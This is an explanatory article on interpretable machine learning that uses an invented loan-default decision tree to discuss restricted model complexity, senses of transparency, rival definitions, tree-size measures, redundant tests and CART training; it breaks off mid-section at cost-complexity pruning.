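# Interpretable AI as restricted complexity: models small or simple enough for users to follow

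## What an interpretable model is

In machine learning, an interpretable model is one simple enough for a person to follow how it gets from input to output. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer derives rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer, and these rules are often enormous. A neural network, the type of model behind chatbots and image recognition, can need millions of multiplications for a single prediction, as Molnar notes in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his online textbook on interpretability. Nobody can follow that many steps. One approach is to restrict the model from the start so that training produces something small or simple enough to read. The main alternative is to train a model of any size and then study it with separate methods.

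### A loan example

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 old loans. Each record shows the borrower's yearly income, debt ratio (the share of income already going to debt payments) and number of late payments in the previous two years, all as of the day of the application. It also shows whether the borrower later defaulted, or stopped repaying, as 200 did. The lender wants to predict which new applicants will default.

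Income, debt ratio and late payments are the features, or input variables. A model is a function that turns one applicant's features into an output, here the prediction "default" or "repay". Writing for physicists, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) similarly define a model in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* as a fixed function with parameters, which are numbers that a fitting procedure, called training, sets from past data.

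The lender trains the model on 800 of the loans and holds back the other 200. The model's held-out accuracy is the share of those 200 loans whose outcomes it predicts correctly. This matters because a large enough model can store the 800 outcomes and score perfectly on them, yet be useless for new applicants.

A decision tree is a model that consists of yes-or-no tests. Each test compares one feature with a cut-off, and the result leads either to another test or to an end point, the leaf, which gives the prediction. Molnar, in *Decision trees*, describes training as repeated splitting: the tests divide the data into subsets, every past case ends up in exactly one leaf, and the average outcome in that leaf becomes its prediction. With only two possible outcomes, this amounts to a majority vote of past borrowers. An invented tree with three tests, and the 800 training loans sorted by it, might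 look like this:

- Top test: has the applicant made two or more late payments? If yes (200 loans), go to the income test. If no (600 loans), go to the debt test.
- Income test: is the applicant's income below 30,000 dollars? If yes, predict default (100 loans, of which 70 defaulted). If no, predict repayment (100 loans, of which 30 defaulted).
- Debt test: is the debt ratio above 40%? If yes, predict default (50 loans, of which 30 defaulted). If no, predict repayment (550 loans, of which 30 defaulted).

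Suppose an applicant earns 26,000 dollars, has a debt ratio of 25% and has made three late payments. She starts at the top test, the root. She has made more than two late payments, so the income test comes next, and since her income is below 30,000 dollars, the tree predicts default. Those two tests are her path through the tree. Anyone with the diagram can also see that her debt ratio was not used and that an income of 30,000 dollars would have led to the opposite prediction.

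The tree has four leaves and a depth of two, where depth is the largest number of tests on any path. It classifies 690 of the 800 training loans correctly (86%). Suppose it also classifies 170 of the 200 held-out loans correctly (85%). A lender who predicted that everyone would repay would be right about 80% of the time, so the tree is a useful but modest improvement.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reports that the credit-scoring company FICO uses debt ratio and the number of late payments among the inputs to its credit models. FICO trains these models by logistic regression and has cited interpretability as a reason for that choice. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

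### Restricting the model or explaining it afterwards

On the restricted-complexity definition, the training method can return only models simple enough to follow. If the lender sets the software to consider only trees with at most four leaves, the resulting tree will be short whatever the data. In an earlier edition of Molnar's textbook, *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* describes intrinsic interpretability as the kind that comes from "restricting the complexity of the machine learning model", with short decision trees and sparse linear models as examples. (A linear model is a weighted sum of features, and a sparse one gives non-zero weights to only a few of them.) In the current edition, the algorithm "has to constrain the search" so that it considers only interpretable models.

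The newer wording covers more models. Its simplest example is ordinary linear regression, which restricts the model's form but not its length. A linear model with hundreds of features therefore counts as interpretable by design, but Molnar doubts that anyone should call it entirely interpretable. He would keep that label for very short trees and very sparse linear models, if he used it at all. A person may still be able to interpret individual weights or predictions in the longer models.

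Now suppose the lender lifts the limit and trains a random forest, a collection of several hundred large trees whose predictions the software combines. Nobody can follow that many trees, so the forest is a black box. The lender can still use post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model that a separate method produces after training. One method shuffles the late-payment figures among the applicants and measures how much the forest's error rises. Another trains a small tree to imitate the forest's predictions, and the lender reads the small tree. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, calls post-hoc analysis the long-standing default for neural networks. It also describes most of these methods as limited because they work through added approximations instead of the model's own computation.

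Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, treats an explanation of this sort as a second model that should reproduce most of what the black box does, and argues that important decisions are better made without it. Her example, from lending, is that people who are behind on existing credit are more likely to default on a new loan. That statement could fairly summarize the lender's forest and still give a refused applicant no way to check her own case, which she can do in a few seconds with the three-test tree.

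Rudin defines an interpretable model as one that is "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or obeys what people know about the structure of the field. She insists that the constraint depends on the domain and that no all-purpose definition can exist. A lender could reasonably require monotonicity in late payments, meaning that an extra late payment never lowers the predicted risk when everything else is equal. But a forest of five hundred trees could satisfy that constraint and still be unreadable. Rudin accepts this and describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones, with small models occupying only part of it.

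Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the idea as a training objective, which comes down to this:

$$\min_{f} \; L(f) + C \cdot P(f) \quad \text{over all models } f \text{ that satisfy the constraint}$$

Here $f$ is a candidate model, $L(f)$ is its average loss, which measures how badly it does on the training examples, and $P(f)$ is a penalty for being hard to interpret. Every candidate must satisfy the constraint, but the penalty allows a more complex model if the gain in accuracy is large enough, and $C$ sets how large. For the loan tree, let the loss be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, let the penalty be the number of leaves, and let $C$ be 0.01, so that one leaf counts as much as one percentage point of error. The debt test adds one leaf. Without it, the tree would predict repayment for all 600 borrowers with fewer than two late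 payments and get 60 of them wrong. With it, the tree gets 50 wrong. Ten fewer errors in 800 is a reduction of 1.25 percentage points, which is more than the one point added by the extra leaf, so the test stays. If $C$ were 0.02, the test would be removed.

The formula does not settle the hard part, which is choosing the penalty and the constraint. Rudin and colleagues admit that a solution will not necessarily be interpretable enough to use, and that settling on a suitable definition may take several rounds with experts in the field. Molnar's instruction to search only among interpretable models has the same gap, because it does not specify which models are interpretable. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) define the problem as minimising error subject to the model being "interpretable" for some target user. They keep the word in quotation marks,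 describe its formal conditions as an open question, and then propose their own theory of them.

A size limit is the most common way to fill the gap when the data are a table of meaningful features, like the loan records. It is less convincing for other kinds of data. To use an example from Rudin and colleagues, no one would find a classifier of photographs interpretable just because it used only a few pixels. A size limit also doesn't prevent secrecy. Rudin counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it proprietary, so even the three-test tree would be a black box if the lender kept it secret.

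### Three senses of transparency

Defining an interpretable model as one that people can follow requires saying what it means to follow a model. Lipton complained that papers repeatedly called their models interpretable without explaining what they meant, and he separated several ideas that the word had been used for. He first distinguished transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from it. He then distinguished three senses of transparency.

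Simulatability applies to the model as a whole. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The loan tree easily meets this standard, since any applicant's case takes two comparisons. Lipton observes that, in this sense, an interpretable model is a simple model.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation, as the test for two or more late payments does. If the lender replaced that feature with "component 7", a mixture of forty bank-account statistics, a clerk could still make the comparison and reach the right leaf, but wouldn't know what the comparison meant. The tree would be simulatable but not decomposable. A linear model with 2,000 plainly named features has the opposite problem, because every weight seems to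 have a meaning but nobody can do the sum by hand in reasonable time. Even the meaning of the weights can be unreliable. In Lipton's example of a flu-risk model, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. For linear models, training provably converges to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had no such guarantee when Lipton wrote. This property does not depend directly on the size of the finished model, so the 2,000-feature linear model can have it.

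Restricted complexity is mainly about simulatability. Limiting a decision tree to four leaves means there are fewer parts to explain, but it doesn't make the features meaningful or prove anything about the training procedure. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, read Rudin's broader definition, by contrast, as giving up simulatability and coming close to decomposability and algorithmic transparency. They seem right about what her definition requires, though the sparse models she recommends for tabular data are usually simple enough to work through by hand.

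Simulatability makes it hard to list approved model types because, Lipton argues, a model of any type can be too big for a person to simulate. Human capacity is limited, so people may disagree about what counts as a reasonable time to work through a model, but only within a few orders of magnitude. He concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not interpretable in themselves, and that a deep tree could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network.

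A small neural network can have far fewer parts than a large decision tree. Consider a network for the loan problem with two intermediate units. Each unit multiplies the three features by weights, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. The output then combines the two units using two more weights and another constant. The network has eleven numbers, and a person with a calculator could work out a prediction in a couple of minutes. A tree with 1,000 leaves contains 999 tests. The tree is probably more decomposable, though, because it is harder to say what each of the eleven numbers means.

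The tree can also be partly defended as simulatable. If its branches are evenly balanced, 1,000 leaves require a depth of only ten, so each applicant faces at most ten of the 999 tests. Lipton suggested that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. A refused applicant might be satisfied with seeing the tests applied to her, but an auditor who wants to know how the lender treats everybody would have to read all 999.

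Quinlan described this difficulty in decision trees long before Lipton wrote. In *Simplifying Decision Trees*, a memo from MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab, he observed that trees built by the methods of the day were accurate and efficient but often too complex for experts to understand. He questioned whether such a structure should be called knowledge, however well it worked. Gambhir and colleagues make a related point more mathematically, comparing interpretability to description length, roughly the length of the shortest complete description of a model. They hold that machine-learned models differ from the classical models of physics only in size.

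### Rival definitions

Many researchers use "interpretable" differently. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) compares definitions from thirteen publications, and the definitions differ enough to change which models count as interpretable.

One of the thirteen comes from Berente and colleagues (2021), who write that interpretability "highlights the interpreter, not the algorithm". In their view, an algorithm is interpretable enough for a particular person if that person can understand what it is doing. It may not be interpretable enough for someone who has less training or learns better from pictures. Counting the loan tree's leaves therefore can't establish that it is interpretable. The loan officer might understand the tree, but an applicant who has never seen a tree diagram might not. A statistician who had worked with the 1,000-leaf tree for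 years might reasonably claim to understand it.

This is a good objection, and supporters of restricted complexity can accept most of it. Sokol and Vogt point out that every version of the concept presupposes an observer, and that when the observer is left unstated, it is usually someone with technical training and knowledge of the field. *GFGE*, a paper from October 2026, defines a model's interpretability relative to an observer and the question that observer wants to settle. Still, the differences between people have limits. Barbiero and colleagues also define interpretability relative to a user, but they give that user limited computing power. Their example is a rule with a thousand conditions, which can be well formed even though no human can meaningfully process it. A size limit is best understood as a guess about what the intended reader can follow. It can rule out models that nobody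 could follow, but it cannot guarantee that a given person will follow the rest.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, departs further from restricted complexity. He adopts Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and he uses the word interchangeably with explainability. Making decisions inherently easier to understand is then one of several routes to interpretability, and explaining them afterwards is another. The lender's random forest could therefore qualify if a post-hoc explanation conveyed why it had refused someone. Under the restricted-complexity definition, the forest would not qualify however good the explanation was, because it would still be just as large.

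Miller also draws on research in philosophy and psychology to argue that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. The applicant wants to know why she was refused when others were approved. Her path through the tree contains a good answer (an income of 30,000 dollars would have changed the prediction), but somebody has to pick it out, and a path with ten tests might contain several. A size limit doesn't address this, which is a reason to think about explanation even when the model is small. It is a weaker reason to use "interpretable" for both readability and explanation, because a person who hears the word used in Miller's sense cannot tell whether the model is readable or only comes with an explanation.

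An earlier edition of Molnar's textbook follows Miller in using "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably. Its chapter *Interpretability* also defines interpretability as the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result. This definition is close to simulatability, and it is practical because researchers can test it by giving people a model and some inputs and asking them to predict the results.

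Other authors distinguish interpretability from explainability, but in different ways. For Gambhir and colleagues, interpretability concerns a model's structure, while explainability concerns how that structure connects to existing knowledge of the subject. The loan tree is interpretable on their account even if nobody can say why the cut-off should be 30,000 dollars. Broniatowski (2021), another of the thirteen in the comparison by Zschech and colleagues, nearly reverses the usual vocabulary. On this account, an explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, and an interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and its users' goals. Tracing the applicant through the tree would then explain the prediction, while interpreting it would mean something like recognising that she is too risky for this kind of loan.

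Finally, Molnar separates restricted models from models explained after training, but concedes that the line is blurred. Logistic regression is a standard example of an interpretable model, yet people usually have to convert its weights into odds after training to make sense of them. Boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many trees trained one after another, normally count as black boxes. But if each tree may contain only one test, the sum becomes much like a set of separate curves, one per feature, which people can read. Molnar advises accepting the blurred line and mixing methods freely.

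Although the line is blurred, it still marks a difference that matters to the applicant. Sokol and Vogt suggest looking at where an explanation gets its information. If somebody extracts her ten tests from the 1,000-leaf tree after training, the tests still come directly from the model, so they are guaranteed to be true of it. The small tree that imitates the random forest is a separate model and may be wrong about her case. By this criterion, the large tree counts as interpretable for any single prediction. The restricted-complexity definition would still exclude it, because a lender who wanted to check the whole lending policy before using it would have to read 1,000 leaves.

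## Deciding what the user must follow and how large the model may be

A refused applicant needs to follow only her own path through the lender's decision tree, while an auditor needs to follow the whole tree. A size limit that suits one may be useless to the other, so the lender has to decide who will read the model, and for what purpose, before setting the limit.

Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, makes the same distinction for shops that send discounts to selected customers. Zhang writes that interpretable models typically offer a "dictionary" of rules in which users have to look up their own case. Zhang instead requires the shop's whole policy to fit in one short sentence, such as offering the discount to anyone who lives in Chicago and has not bought anything in thirty days. A dictionary can be far longer because nobody has to read all of it.

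### How trees grow with depth

Each extra level of yes-or-no tests can double the number of leaves in a decision tree. A tree of depth $d$ therefore has at most $2^d$ leaves and $2^d - 1$ tests, but classifying one applicant takes at most $d$ of those tests.

| Depth | Most leaves possible | Most tests in the whole tree | Most tests for one applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 5 |
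| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 | 20 |

At one test per second, an applicant could check her path through the largest tree in the table in 20 seconds, while the auditor would need about 12 days of continuous work to check the whole tree. Lipton's doubts about deep trees therefore apply mainly to the auditor.

These figures are upper bounds, and real trees are usually lopsided. The lender's 800 training loans could not fill a tree of depth 20, since every leaf needs at least one loan. A tree of depth 20 can also have as few as 21 leaves, if one of the two answers to every test leads straight to a prediction. That tree would fit on a page, but some applicants would face all 20 tests. A full tree of depth five has 32 leaves and takes longer to read, but no applicant faces more than five tests.

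Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction*, describe both mismatches, trees with many leaves but short paths and trees with few leaves but long paths. They use path length as a rough measure of the effort of inspecting one prediction, and report the number of leaves separately. Their method favours the applicant because it caps the depth at a small number, such as four, but lets a test divide a feature into several ranges instead of two. With three ranges per test, a tree of depth four could have up to 81 leaves instead of 16.

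On 21 data sets, these trees had the best average balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of the single trees trained under the same depth limit, but they also had more leaves than the others. Counting steps also makes them look slightly easier to follow than they are. Placing an income in one of three ranges counts as one step, but a person may have to compare the income with two cut-offs, which an ordinary tree would count as two tests.

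### Why trees repeat themselves

Trees also swell because one branch cannot borrow tests from another. To see this, let the lender in the invented example record the length of each loan as well, and let the model predict default for anyone who meets either of two rules:

- two or more late payments and an income below 30,000 dollars
- a debt ratio above 40% and a loan of more than five years

A tree for this policy might start with late payments. Applicants with fewer than two cannot meet the late-payment rule, so they go on to the debt and loan-length tests. Applicants with two or more go to the income test, and those who earn at least 30,000 dollars then need the debt and loan-length tests as well. Because the two groups are on different branches, the tree has to contain both tests twice, which makes six tests for four conditions.

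More rules make this much worse. Consider a policy of the form "(A and B) or (C and D) or ...", with $k$ pairs of separate conditions, and a tree that tests the pairs in turn. The tree needs two tests for the opening pair. The applicant can fail that pair in two ways, by failing A or by passing A and failing B, and each way needs its own copy of the tree for the remaining pairs. If $T_k$ is the number of tests for $k$ pairs, then

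$$T_k = 2 + 2T_{k-1}, \quad T_0 = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad T_k = 2^{k+1} - 2.$$

A tree needs 2 tests to represent one two-condition rule, 6 for two rules, 14 for three and 30 for four. The auditor could read the four rules in four lines, but the equivalent tree has 30 tests and 31 leaves. The tree's size matters less to applicants. The longest path has eight tests, and if each condition held independently for half of all applicants, the average applicant would go through only about four.

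Pruning can remove branches of a trained tree that reflect chance patterns in the data, but it cannot remove the second copy of the debt and loan-length tests without changing predictions. Much of this tree's size comes from the tree format, so an auditor would do better to ask for the policy as a list of rules.

### Choosing what to count

The common measures of size suit different readers.

| Measure | What it counts | Task it mainly serves |
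|---|---|---|
| Leaves | End points of the tree | Following the whole model |
| Depth | Tests on the longest path | Following the hardest single prediction |
| Average path length | Tests that a typical case meets | Following a typical prediction |
| Distinct features on a path | Different inputs tested before a prediction | Explaining one prediction |
| Non-zero weights | Features that a linear model uses | Both, since every prediction uses every weight |
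| Number of rules | Separate if-then statements | Following the whole model |
| Length of rules | Conditions in each statement | Following one prediction |

Several of these measures overlap. Each path from a tree's root to a leaf can be rewritten as an if-then rule, so a tree has as many rules as leaves, as *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) points out. A tree with yes-or-no tests always has one more leaf than it has tests, so limiting either number also limits the other.

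In an ordered list, rule length can understate the work of following a prediction. The earliest matching rule decides, so an applicant who matches the tenth rule must also check that the first nine do not apply to her, even if her own rule has only two conditions.

Average path length depends on who the applicants are. The smaller loan tree, without the debt test, applies one test to 600 borrowers and two to the other 200, an average of $(600 \times 1 + 200 \times 2)/800 = 1.25$ tests. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (Schaaf, Huber and Maucher, 2019) uses this measure for trees that imitate neural networks, and equates it with the average length of the corresponding rules. This is correct only if each rule is weighted by the number of cases it covers. The unweighted average for the loan tree's three rules would be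 $(1 + 2 + 2)/3 \approx 1.67$ tests.

*Regularized impurity reduction* (2022) uses the expected number of tests to measure "local" interpretability, arguing that each test added to a rule makes it more obscure to the user. But this average can be low even when the people who most need an explanation have longer paths. In the smaller loan tree, all 100 borrowers predicted to default are on two-test paths, and the average of 1.25 comes mostly from people who would get their loans and have nothing to dispute.

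The lender could address this with the training method from *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules* (Souza, Cicalese and colleagues, 2022), which accepts a weight for each case. Giving extra weight to borrowers who defaulted would push the training towards shorter explanations for people like them.

Even the length of a path can overstate what the applicant has to understand. Suppose that a larger loan tree sends someone through these four tests:

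1. Two or more late payments? Yes.
2. Income below 50,000 dollars? Yes.
3. Four or more late payments? Yes.
4. Income below 30,000 dollars? Yes.

Anyone with four or more late payments has at least two, and anyone earning less than 30,000 dollars earns less than 50,000. The path can therefore be shortened to two conditions, "four or more late payments and an income below 30,000 dollars", without changing its meaning. The original path has a length of four but uses only two distinct features.

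Souza and colleagues call the number of distinct features on a path its explanation size, and they train trees to keep it small. On a data set called Sensorless, they compare two trees of equal size and similar accuracy. In the tree trained with CART, a standard method, the rule for one group of about 11,500 cases had conditions on three features. In the tree trained with their own method, the rule for a similar group used one feature, which had to lie between −0.01 and 0.03. This difference does not show in the number of leaves or in the depth limit, which was four for both trees.

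Fewer features can mean longer paths, because the tree may have to test the same feature repeatedly. Souza and colleagues proved that this conflict is limited. For any set of $n$ training cases that a tree can classify perfectly, some perfect tree has the smallest possible worst-case explanation size and a depth of at most $2d^* + \log n$, where $d^*$ is the smallest depth of any perfect tree. They also proved that no method can always achieve the minimum of both. The guarantee is fairly loose. With 1,024 cases, a $d^*$ of ten and base-two logarithms, it allows a depth of 30. On 20 real data sets, their practical algorithm was about as accurate as CART and gave much simpler explanations.

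### Tests that a prediction does not need

Merging repeated tests can still leave unnecessary tests on a path. In the six-test tree for the two lending rules, an applicant with three late payments, an income of 45,000 dollars, a debt ratio of 50% and a seven-year loan passes through tests on all four features before the tree predicts default. Her debt ratio and the length of her loan were enough for that prediction, whatever her payment record and income. With a clean payment record, she would have reached the other copy of those two tests and the same prediction. With a lower income, she would have met the late-payment rule, which also predicts default.

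Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, studied how often a path in a decision tree includes features that aren't needed to explain the prediction. They look for a set of features on the path whose tested values guarantee the prediction whatever the other features are, and where removing any feature would lose that guarantee. One of their algorithms drops a feature from the path and searches the tree for a leaf with a different prediction that can now be reached. If it finds one, it puts the feature back. Otherwise, the feature was redundant.

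Even trees that researchers built to be as small as possible can contain unnecessary tests. In one such tree, for tic-tac-toe positions, Izza and colleagues found a path that tests five squares, although the top-right and bottom-right corners are enough to determine the prediction. In a tree for predicting reoffending, a path has four tests on prior offences, age and juvenile crimes. The juvenile-crimes test is unnecessary because having exactly two prior offences and being no older than 25 is enough for the prediction.

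Better training cannot always fix this. Suppose a model predicts default if an applicant has at least one of $m$ warning signs. Any tree that gets every case right must check the signs one after another, stopping when it finds one. An applicant whose only warning sign is the last one checked goes through $m$ tests, even though that sign alone guarantees the prediction. With ten warning signs, nine of the tests on her path are redundant, whatever order the training method chose.

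Redundancy in trained trees is common but usually milder. Izza and colleagues used a commercial tool to train trees of depth at most six. On a lending data set, 73% of the tree's 23 paths contained at least one redundant feature, and on those paths an average of 25% of the features were redundant. On two data sets for recognising handwritten digits and letters, almost no paths had redundant features.

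They conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. Redundancy does little harm if interpretability instead means simulatability, because an applicant who follows a path with a redundant test still arrives at the right prediction and can see how the tree got there. But the redundant test can mislead her about the reasons for the prediction. She might spend a year raising her income when only her debt ratio and the length of the loan mattered.

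A computer can remove redundant tests in a fraction of a second, so the lender could easily give each applicant the shorter version. But an applicant cannot verify it the way she can verify her full path. To confirm that income made no difference, she would have to check other branches to make sure none leads to a different prediction. A guarantee about one prediction therefore depends on the rest of the tree, which is a reason to keep the whole tree fairly small even if applicants are its only readers.

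### The argument from short-term memory

People who want a definite limit often choose seven. Rudin calls sparsity a useful measure of interpretability for tabular data because humans can handle at most seven, plus or minus two, "cognitive entities" at once. The figure comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) by the psychologist George Miller (not the Miller who wrote about explanation). He found sevens in several kinds of experiment, including tests of how many digits people can repeat immediately after hearing them. He did not say whether these results had a common cause, but he suspected "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

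Miller later rejected the use of his paper as a rule for documents. Tufte (2003), in *The magical number seven, plus or minus two*, reproduces Miller's reply to an editor whose director had banned lists of more than seven or perhaps nine items. Miller wrote that seven was a limit on immediate recall and on telling apart stimuli that differ in a single respect, such as pitch or loudness, and that neither limit had anything to do with how well people understand printed text. He had already seen the number used to support local laws on how many items a billboard could display.

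The argument fails even with a lower estimate of memory capacity. Stephanie Walter's *Your navigation menu doesn’t need Miller’s 7±2 rule*, an article for web designers, cites research published by Nelson Cowan in 2001 that puts the capacity of short-term memory nearer four items. But someone reading a tree on paper does not have to memorise it. The applicant compares her income with a cut-off, moves to the next test and can forget the one before. Tufte asks whether the rule of seven would apply to a telephone book, which has thousands of entries. People can easily find one number in it, although none of them could describe the whole book.

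The rule is also hard to apply because it does not specify what counts as an item. A limit of seven tests on a path would allow a tree with 128 leaves, while a limit of seven leaves would allow a tree of depth three.

Memory matters for some tasks. Rudin values sparse models partly because they let people see how variables act jointly, and comparing several branches means keeping several conditions in mind. Someone who hears a clerk explain a decision over the telephone has no diagram to consult. Zhang's limit on sentences fits that situation better than a general rule would, because Zhang wants policies that staff can convey in conversation and cites research on explanation that people do not commonly understand sentences with more than five clauses. These are good reasons for a small model, but they do not establish a single size limit for every reader.

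The lender could instead start from the work readers must do. If the auditor has one eight-hour day and wants five minutes for each leaf, the tree can have up to 96 leaves. If the lender also thinks that applicants will tolerate five tests, a depth limit of five meets both requirements, since it permits at most 32 leaves. The five minutes and the five tests are guesses, so the lender should try the tree out on some auditors and applicants before relying on it.

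### Models that are too small

A smaller model is not always easier to understand. If it were, the best decision tree would have a single test. A standard data set describes 8,124 mushrooms by 22 features, including odour, cap and gills, and labels each as edible or poisonous. A tree with one test can predict that a mushroom is edible if it smells of almond or anise or has no smell, and poisonous otherwise. According to the data set's documentation, this rule is right in 98.5% of cases.

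The tree has two leaves, and anyone can learn it in seconds, but they would learn very little about mushrooms from it. It classes all 3,528 odourless mushrooms as edible, and its only mistakes are the 120 of these that are poisonous. Adding a test for a green spore print catches 72 of them. Izza and colleagues trained a mushroom tree with 39 nodes (19 tests and 20 leaves) and a test accuracy that rounds to 100%. A forager would find this tree slower to read but more useful, even though 80% of its paths contained a redundant feature.

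In a 2014 position paper, *Comprehensible Classification Models*, the computer scientist Alex Freitas objected to using size as the only criterion. He argued that size is a syntactic measure that ignores what the parts of the model mean. For instance, replacing late payments with an obscure "component 7" would not change the loan tree's depth or number of leaves.

Ambiguous wording can also lead users to misread a short model. The best three-clause policy in Zhang's study selects customers who were among the bigger spenders at Christmas and were not among the bigger spenders in spring or were among the smaller spenders in the previous year's holiday promotion. Zhang means the last clause as a separate way to qualify for the discount, but a customer could just as easily read it as an alternative to only the clause about spring, which would make it a different policy.

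Freitas also warned that users may distrust a model that seems too simple for its subject. Sometimes users are just prejudiced in favour of complexity, but a forager who knew that some poisonous mushrooms have no smell would be right to reject the one-test tree, even though it is easy to follow.

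## Keeping a decision tree small during training

Once the lender has chosen a limit, such as 32 leaves, the training method has to keep the tree within it. Most methods build a tree greedily, adding the test that is best at each step without considering later ones. If nothing stops them, they usually produce a tree far too large to read. The lender can stop the growth early, cut the tree back afterwards, or use a slower method that searches all the small trees for the best one.

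### How CART builds a tree

The best-known greedy method is CART (classification and regression trees), which Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. It begins with all 800 training loans at the root and works downwards:

1. If all the loans at this point had the same outcome, or the tree has reached a size limit, make a leaf that predicts the majority outcome.
2. Otherwise, try every feature with every useful cut-off and pick the test that makes the two resulting groups least mixed.
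3. Divide the loans with that test and repeat the procedure on each group.

With 800 loans, there are at most 799 useful income cut-offs, because any two cut-offs between the same neighbouring incomes in the data divide the loans in the same way.

CART usually measures how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity. If a share $p$ of the group defaulted, the impurity is

$$G = 1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2.$$

It is 0 if every loan had the same outcome and 0.5 if half of the borrowers defaulted. Of the lender's 800 training loans, 160 defaulted, which gives the root an impurity of $1 - 0.2^2 - 0.8^2 = 0.32$. The late-payments test separates 200 loans with 100 defaults (impurity 0.50) from 600 loans with 60 defaults (impurity 0.18). Weighted by group size, the average is

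$$\frac{200}{800} \times 0.50 + \frac{600}{800} \times 0.18 = 0.26.$$

Suppose 100 of the 800 borrowers had a debt ratio above 40%, and 60 of those 100 defaulted, along with 100 of the other 700. Starting with the debt test would give an average of about 0.274, so CART starts with late payments.

Choosing the test that leaves the fewest errors would instead favor the debt test. With the best predictions, the debt test alone reduces the number of loans predicted wrongly from 160 to 140, while the late-payments test alone leaves it at 160. But the late-payments test isolates a group in which the income test then removes 40 of the 100 errors. Gini impurity counts a split like this as an improvement even though the split removes no errors by itself.

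Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) argue in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* that this advantage exists only because greedy training is short-sighted. They trained trees with seven measures. Greedy trees did better on new data with Gini impurity and similar measures than with a plain count of errors, while trees found by a full search did better with the count of errors.

### Why the tree keeps growing

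Gini impurity alone does not provide CART with a stopping point, because dividing a mixed group cannot raise the average impurity, and some test will nearly always lower it a little, if only by chance.

One leaf of the loan tree predicts repayment for 550 borrowers, 30 of whom defaulted. One of the 30 might have earned 41,250 dollars, while the borrowers in that leaf with the nearest incomes, 41,200 and 41,300 dollars, both repaid. Two more income tests would put this defaulter in a separate leaf. The training error would fall by one loan, and the tree would predict default for any new applicant in that part of the tree who earned between 41,225 and 41,275 dollars. There is no reason to expect that prediction to be right. Doing the same for the other 29 defaulters could add dozens of leaves that reflect chance patterns in the training data.

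Van der Linden and colleagues could measure this effect because they generated some of their data from trees with eight leaves, so any further leaves were superfluous. When trained on more than 1,000 cases, CART without a depth limit predicted new cases perfectly but used 11 leaves. When they mislabeled a large share of the training cases, CART's trees became much larger and less accurate than those of the other methods, even with pruning.

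A tree can also grow too large to read without overfitting. On three large real data sets, CART's accuracy kept rising with more data while its trees grew to as many as tens of thousands of nodes, so many of the tests in those trees must have captured real patterns. Guarding against noise therefore will not necessarily keep a tree small.

### Stopping rules

The simplest remedy is to add a limit to the first step of the procedure. A maximum depth applies equally to every branch, even if one needs five tests and another needs one. A maximum number of leaves lets the software add tests wherever they help most. The limit can also be a minimum number of examples per leaf. If every leaf must contain at least 50 of the 800 loans, the tree can have no more than 16 leaves, and no leaf can contain only the defaulter who earned 41,250 dollars.

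These rules combine well. In *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2024) limited their trees to a depth of four, with at least 50 training cases per leaf, partly so that a tree could fit on an A4 page. They worried that some leaves would be much less reliable than the tree as a whole. In the lender's tree, 86% of the training predictions are right, but the leaf for applicants with few late payments and high debt is right for only 30 of its 50 borrowers, so an applicant refused there would be relying on a rule that is 60% accurate.

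Nemecek and colleagues call the accuracy of a tree's worst leaf its leaf accuracy. In an early test on 23 data sets, they compared CART trees limited to a depth of four with CART trees limited to a depth of 20, tuning the actual depth for each. On new data, the shallow trees' leaf accuracy was higher by an average of 21 percentage points on the data sets with some categorical features and 24 points on the purely numerical ones. The gain varied widely between data sets.

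Part of this gap is expected because a deep tree has more leaves, and the worst of many small leaves will often be bad by chance. The deep trees also had no cost-complexity pruning, which would have removed some of those leaves. Bad leaves still matter to the people whose cases fall in them. The shallow trees were also about 1.6 points ahead in overall accuracy, but only with a separate black-box model added to each leaf, so that figure does not show that a shallow tree alone predicts better.

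Another rule, stopping when the next test would not reduce the number of errors, can end growth too early. On the loan data, it would stop CART at the root, because the late-payments test corrects no errors until the income test follows it. Breiman and colleagues instead let the tree grow too large, then cut it back once the value of the later tests is known.

### Cost-complexity pruning

Cost-complexity pruning gives every pruned version of the large tree a score:

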